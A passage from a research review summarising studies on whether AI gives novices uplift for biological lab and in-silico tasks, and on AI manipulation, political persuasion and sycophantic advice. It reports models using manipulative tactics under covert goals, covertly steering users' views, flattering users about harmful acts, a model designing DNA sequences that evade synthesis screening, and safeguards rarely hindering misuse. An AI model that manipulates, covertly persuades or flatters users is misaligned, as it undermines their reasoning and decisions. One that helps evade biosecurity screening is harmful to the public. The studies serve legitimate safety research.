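The result surprised most people who had made a forecast. Before it was known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

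The virologists' main mistake was expecting almost a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The groups were too small to rank with confidence, but experts who disagree about what AI adds may really be disagreeing about what beginners can do without it, which the trial measured.

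After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 forecasters did not change their estimate. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. One reason they did not put it higher may be that the question also covered accidents, such as a leak from a professional laboratory, which have little to do with what novices can learn. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models.

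### Wrong advice and hands-on skill

One explanation for the small effect is that text conveys tacit knowledge badly. People acquire this knowledge through practice and find it hard to put into words, as with judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, and the AI users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI was helping them.

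However, the pattern of successes does not fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet far more novices succeeded at it than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. More than 80% of each group failed at cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked into the cloning failures with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. The new count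 was:

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 31 followed an approach that could not have worked, and 17 failed with a workable one. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of the 29 people who tried a workable approach), not the 21% that the original count implied. The rate could be lower than 41% because people who chose unworkable approaches might also have been less skilled at lab work.

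Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. As a rough estimate of how much this could matter, if all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task. That is 32%, twice the actual rate, but for only one of the three core tasks.

Wrong advice helps explain why AI users failed, but it is a weaker explanation for why they did no better than the internet group. Explaining the lack of difference also requires knowing how often people without AI chose an approach that could not work, and 18% of them finished the task. Still, in 2025 much of the difficulty evidently lay in planning, where a better model can help directly, and less of it lay in manual skill than people had assumed.

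Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, in which case the forecasters' 7% may prove too low. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the models' answers, not on what novices did with them.

Participants may also have used AI poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, is a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR. METR (2026) points out that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. They can therefore understate what people will achieve after months of practice, or with tools that others build on top of the model. It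 is unknown whether the trials understate or overstate real effects overall.

Some researchers think the hands-on barrier was never very high. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In a later analysis, cited by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers also argue that the barrier is exaggerated, and show that current models can give accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. But accurate guidance is only part of what a novice needs. Seventeen people in the cloning task failed despite having a workable approach and plenty of chances to retry. Just as important, 12 people succeeded with hardly any laboratory experience.

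Automation could make manual skill less important for novices who can get access to a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot, following scripts written by an OpenAI model, assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried over about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. None had done this kind of work before. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an older model than most of those in the Active Site trial. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without.

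If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but the results it reports for the two attempts add up to two.

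Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to aim for statistical significance in studies like this, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of where people go wrong. In an early version of their pilot study, a model that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a significance test would not have revealed. Observation alone cannot show how much AI helps, but the cloning recount suggests that researchers can both observe errors and measure AI's effect. Rodriguez and colleagues found the planning errors by reading transcripts from a randomized trial.

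They also point out that if most people can do a task without AI, there is little room for AI to improve the results, and they found that their own task was too easy in this sense. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem with their core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that even a doubling of the completion rate would have been easy to miss.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more favourable results. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no numbers for this. Heavier users may have been more motivated, and so might have done better anyway. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture,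 but the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include a strong association. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that using AI more would help a given person.

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

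### Larger gains on screen

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to design and coding problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone from task to task. Another 47 people with technical training did the long problems, usually one each, with or without AI.

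Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). The share of correct answers rose by a smaller factor, roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The effect is still large, and the interval is far from 1.

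On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31%. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. These comparisons may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

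The models often did better without a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, about twice the score of novices with AI (S was about 0.5 in the notation of Vaccaro and colleagues). An attacker who simply copied the model's answers on these tasks would probably do better than the average participant, so the trial understates what people could get from the models. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. That makes this result the weakest evidence that the human adds something.

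AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left less for AI to add. This result is less reliable than the others because something was accidentally left out of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

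These participants used many of the same models as participants in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why the effects differ so much. A better explanation is that a novice can get full credit on a written test by copying a correct answer she doesn't understand, whereas in a laboratory she has to act on the answer, notice when something has gone wrong, and get dozens of other things right.

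She may also fail to notice that the answer is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. In the Active Site trial, a wrong choice at the planning stage could waste days of laboratory work, whereas a confident mistake on a test loses one mark.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, since people can meet refusals without mentioning them, and exam questions look less suspicious than requests for help with a weapon. But the safeguards did not prevent novices from using AI to answer difficult questions about dangerous biology.

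Writing a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to laboratory work than answering questions is. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale and has confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written ones are feasible. The 4.7 figure is also an odds ratio, so the success rate it implies with AI depends on the success rate without AI, which the report does not give. If 5% succeeded without AI, the ratio implies that about 20% would with it. If 30% did, it implies about 67%. The result is good evidence that AI helps people write instructions, but novices may still be unable to carry out a feasible protocol they have written. The Active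 Site figure of 1.4 compares success rates, not odds, so it cannot be compared directly with 4.16 or 4.7.

### Novices and experts

Chan and colleagues describe two early trials of attack planning, both from 2024, that found little effect. In OpenAI's study of 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. A year later, Anthropic's trial of bioweapons acquisition plans found a 2.5-fold gain with Claude Opus 4, but the trial was small and participants only wrote plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, using a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

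By 2026 Anthropic was also testing whether AI helps people who already know biology. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, lists a virology protocol trial and a "creative biology" trial. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, the virology protocols that participants wrote averaged 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan both benefited greatly from AI help and was likely to succeed.

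Mythos Preview users made about a third fewer critical errors than Opus 4.6 users. But Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors than users of its predecessor, so some of the variation is probably noise. These counts compare models with one another, so they don't measure uplift, which requires a comparison with experts working without AI. The gap between test scores and protocol quality is more informative. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average, but its users still averaged more than four critical failures.

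A trial can measure how much help people get from a model, but a developer also has to decide how much help is a reason to act. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states in its risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might well have met the old one.

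Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in their own field would mainly gain speed and help with problems, since they already have the basic skills. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all their participants were close to the bottom of the scale, so the result hardly tests the idea.

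Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. If AI allowed even a tiny fraction of the public to make a dangerous virus, there would be far more potential attackers. Experts also matter because they need much less help and start with a better chance of success, so even a small uplift ratio can add more successes per attempt for them than a large one does for novices. Which group matters more depends on how many novices and how many trained teams would try, which no uplift trial measures.

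The randomized laboratory trials recruited novices, while the trials with experts asked for written protocols and plans. METR explains that testing teams of experts on new research is harder because they are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and research that could contribute to a weapon requires closer supervision. A trial with trained biologists in a laboratory would nevertheless fill the largest gap in this evidence. If they gain as little as novices did in 2025, hands-on work probably limits the value of AI for almost everyone. If they gain much more, the reassuring results from the novice trials do not apply to trained biologists.

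### Intent, acquisition and release

All of these studies used willing participants and harmless or hypothetical goals, so they provide no evidence about how many people want to cause a disease outbreak, or whether talking to a chatbot makes anyone more or less likely to try.

Participants in these trials also did not have to obtain dangerous materials. Hong and colleagues did not test whether people could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. Their participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, supervised by safety officers, and did not have to hide their work. In Anthropic's planning trial, people wrote about acquiring a weapon, but nobody tested whether a supplier would fill the order. Anthropic separately tested whether Mythos Preview, working by itself, could get past the screening that suppliers of synthetic DNA use to catch dangerous orders. According to *RSP Evaluations*,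 the model could design sequences that evaded screening or sequences that would assemble correctly, but could not reliably design sequences that did both.

Even the laboratory work was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did the tasks separately, with supplied materials, so they never had to carry one project from beginning to end. The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning often is. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants could not study at home, ask an experienced friend, or continue after eight weeks, and an attacker might do all three.

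The laboratory trials do not test release, and a planning trial can test only what people write about it. A person who has made a virus still has to produce enough of it, keep it infectious and expose people to it, but the Active Site trial ended when a participant submitted a sample of a virus that cannot spread. The laboratory trials therefore do not measure how much AI would help with those later steps.

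## Experiments on manipulation and persuasion

Participants in experiments on manipulation stand in for possible victims, rather than for possible attackers as in the biology trials, so researchers can observe the people at risk and record whether they change their minds, sign something or part with money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

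### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm comes from the manipulation attempt itself, because a model that plays on someone's guilt or invents a deadline undermines their ability to reason, even if they ignore the attempt. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. The researchers measured process harm by how often the model used manipulative tactics, and used changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

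Each experiment covered one subject (public policy, personal finance or health) in one country. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Covert goal only: the model had the same kind of goal, but instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
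- Control: participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants rated their opinion again. They then had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a civic group. In finance, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake what appeared to be a real $1 bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply. The researchers explained at the end that the civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

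The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, with the odds ratio against the control group in brackets. "Switched" applies to people whose first opinion opposed the side the model or cards favoured. "Strengthened" applies to everyone else and means they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Control | Covert goal only | Explicit steering |
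|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened opinion | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
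| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The AI changed opinions much more than it changed actions. Only two of the six measures of action, petition signing and staking the bonus, differed significantly from the control group. In health, the model with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference.

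The differences between topics are hard to interpret because the cards differed too. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group and were persuasive by themselves, while the finance cards strengthened few people's preferences, which left the AI more room to outperform them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training on that topic. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only in Western countries could misjudge the effect elsewhere.

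None of these outcomes shows that anyone was worse off. A participant who staked her bonus risked 50 cents for a chance to gain a dollar, which is not obviously a mistake. Asking to see an adviser might protect someone from a bad decision.

### How often tactics appear and how well they work

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering, and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. But the share of signatures was almost the same in the two conditions, and none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between them.

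In the other subjects, explicit steering sometimes changed more opinions than a covert goal alone. It was significantly more effective at strengthening preferences in finance and on both measures of preference in health. But the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear how much more manipulative the model was. Their conclusion that the frequency of tactics does not consistently predict success is reasonable, but most of its support comes from one subject.

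Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on the information around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt on people who were already resisting. The grader is another weakness, as it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

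A developer who counts manipulative tactics in a model's answers therefore learns about process harm, but cannot infer how many people the model would sway. A low count is not very reassuring either, because when the model was given only a covert goal, it used no detected tactic in 91% of its policy responses and still persuaded 46% of its opponents to switch sides.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern political opinions, and most of them measure persuasion in general, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most advanced models moved agreement by about 9 to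 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, however, only 62% of claims by OpenAI's GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing many claims. They still matter for harm, because hearing a confident false claim makes it harder to reason well about the issue, whatever the model's instructions were.

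*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real elections. In the US, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, according to an account republished by Brewminate. In Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by about ten points. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports a shift of nearly 15 points among sceptics of a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The American effect was probably small because most people had firmly made up their minds about Trump. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge, but was larger than that of campaign advertisements.

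Campaigns can also hire people to persuade voters, so the relevant comparison may be with a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, on issues the debaters had chosen and prepared for. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

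### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

Opinions lead to harm mainly when people act on them, but an experiment that measures only opinions may be a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

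Versions of the AI that changed more opinions did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, which may explain the weak correlation. An AI system could therefore do harm by prompting people to act on views they already hold, and a test that measures only changes in opinion would not detect this.

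AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers in one experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence over a control conversation, and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm increased it by 7 pence. The donations were real money, but they also show why changed behaviour is not the same as harm, since few people would say that giving to a children's charity harmed the donor.

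### Forgetting and avoiding the conversation

Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Petrova reports that about a third remained in the election experiments. In the comparison with human experts, which had the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable when participants faced a new decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

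Voters also hear from the other side, but these experiments gave each participant one persuader and no opponent. They therefore do not measure what happens when two campaigns use equally capable chatbots. Critics can also try to discredit a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning about a model's political bias rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise.

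An even greater limit is that people may never have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters who used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After a four-week introduction, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

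Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that if the policy were on a ballot, covert persuasion would have changed support by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21.

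The chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in its group never encountered the policy. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks. But low exposure only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who heard at least one argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

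Timing explains part of the tenfold difference, because participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation but might have encountered the covert arguments weeks earlier. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the rate seen in the 2025 experiments, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month, still roughly four times the effect of covert persuasion.

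Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because participants rated the covertly persuasive version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder might change more opinions, but more of its users would probably notice.

### Effects on elections

Some campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. The number of voters these efforts reach matters at least as much as how persuasive each conversation is. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on ordinary chatbot use for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

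An effect that is large in the laboratory can be small across an electorate. Suppose one voter in 20 has a conversation a month before an election that moves her opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of the effect lasts until she votes. The average opinion across all voters would move by about 0.17 points. That could decide a very close race, but it would be almost impossible to detect among other campaign events, and it could disappear if the other side did the same.

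None of these experiments can show that AI caused an election result. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shape results significantly in the near future, and he worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. The field experiment supports his view of election results, at least for chatbots that people use for other purposes. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that contact voters themselves, or about a time when many more people ask an AI how to vote.

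### The limits on causing harm

Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and very small sums because, they state, deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. The same rule prevents researchers from testing for the most serious outcomes. For example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and no ethical trial could cause that harm to see whether a system meets the threshold.

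Larger samples would not solve the problem of small stakes. Someone who risks a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might be far more careful with her savings. On the other hand, a fraudster can choose lonely or desperate targets and work on them for months, while the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a few minutes. The results could therefore overstate or understate the danger of AI-assisted fraud, and they don't show how much money people lose to it.

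Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to make their experiment more realistic by not asking for consent. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Ho (2025) reports that the forum had 3.8 million users and that the researchers told its moderators only afterwards. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

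The Decoder reports that users awarded the comments 137 "deltas", the forum's mark for an argument that has changed someone's view. That is about one for every 13 comments, from people who did not know they were in a study or talking to a machine. The setting was more realistic than a paid survey, although people who ask strangers to change their minds are not typical. The count also does not show whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

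The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and said that it had caused harm. In the DeepMind study's terms, lying to people about who is speaking to them is process harm even if none of them changed their minds. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and that the university had opened an investigation and said the results would not be published. The experiment damaged the trust of the forum's users and may have contributed very little to science.

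The study by Velez and colleagues is a better model for field tests. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not which topic the chatbot would argue about. Asking for consent in this way may have made them more guarded than ordinary users. Even so, consent and harmless topics do not make every effect reversible. In a preliminary test, some participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and three weeks later they still had a more positive view of social media than the other participants did.

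## Experiments on sycophantic advice

The harm from sycophantic advice may be hard to observe, such as an apology that someone never makes, so most experiments ask people how they feel or what they intend to do. A few follow people for days or weeks, which gives better evidence of whether anything in their lives changed.

### One conversation about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test material came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The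 models also affirmed 47% of statements that described deception, illegal acts or other harmful behaviour.

These rates cover only answers that clearly affirmed the action or clearly did not. For a typical model, that left 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the models endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

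In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines. According to excerpts quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they are often sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their response that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as objective, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user as often as AI does. Meng's objection matters for the 49% figure but has little bearing on the later experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

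In two of these experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. They read an AI reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them, as the forum had, that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight turns. All participants then rated how much they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how many points sycophancy added to or removed from these ratings on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

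| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Willingness to repair fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. The effect was smallest for real conflicts. This may be because people hold firmer views about their own lives than about a story, but that experiment also differed from the others in using a live conversation.

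These ratings are mostly stated intentions. Cheng and colleagues came closest to observing behaviour in an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The difference is large, but writing a letter for a study is not the same as sending one, and in the imagined dilemmas the recipient did not exist. Perry's commentary in the same issue of Science, *In defense of social friction* (2026), summarises the research as showing that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". The research provides good evidence of distorted judgments, but these letters are its only evidence about behaviour.

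There are two other reasons not to treat the lower ratings as harm. First, the experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because disapproving replies made people more contrite, not because flattery made them less so. Second, nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

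Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more willing to return to the model that gave them. Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a sycophantic model. Some saw no label, while others saw a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with a list of the harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

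### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral model and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o, and a second processing step removed any remaining flattery from the neutral one's replies.

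The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Preference for advice from AI relative to close friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
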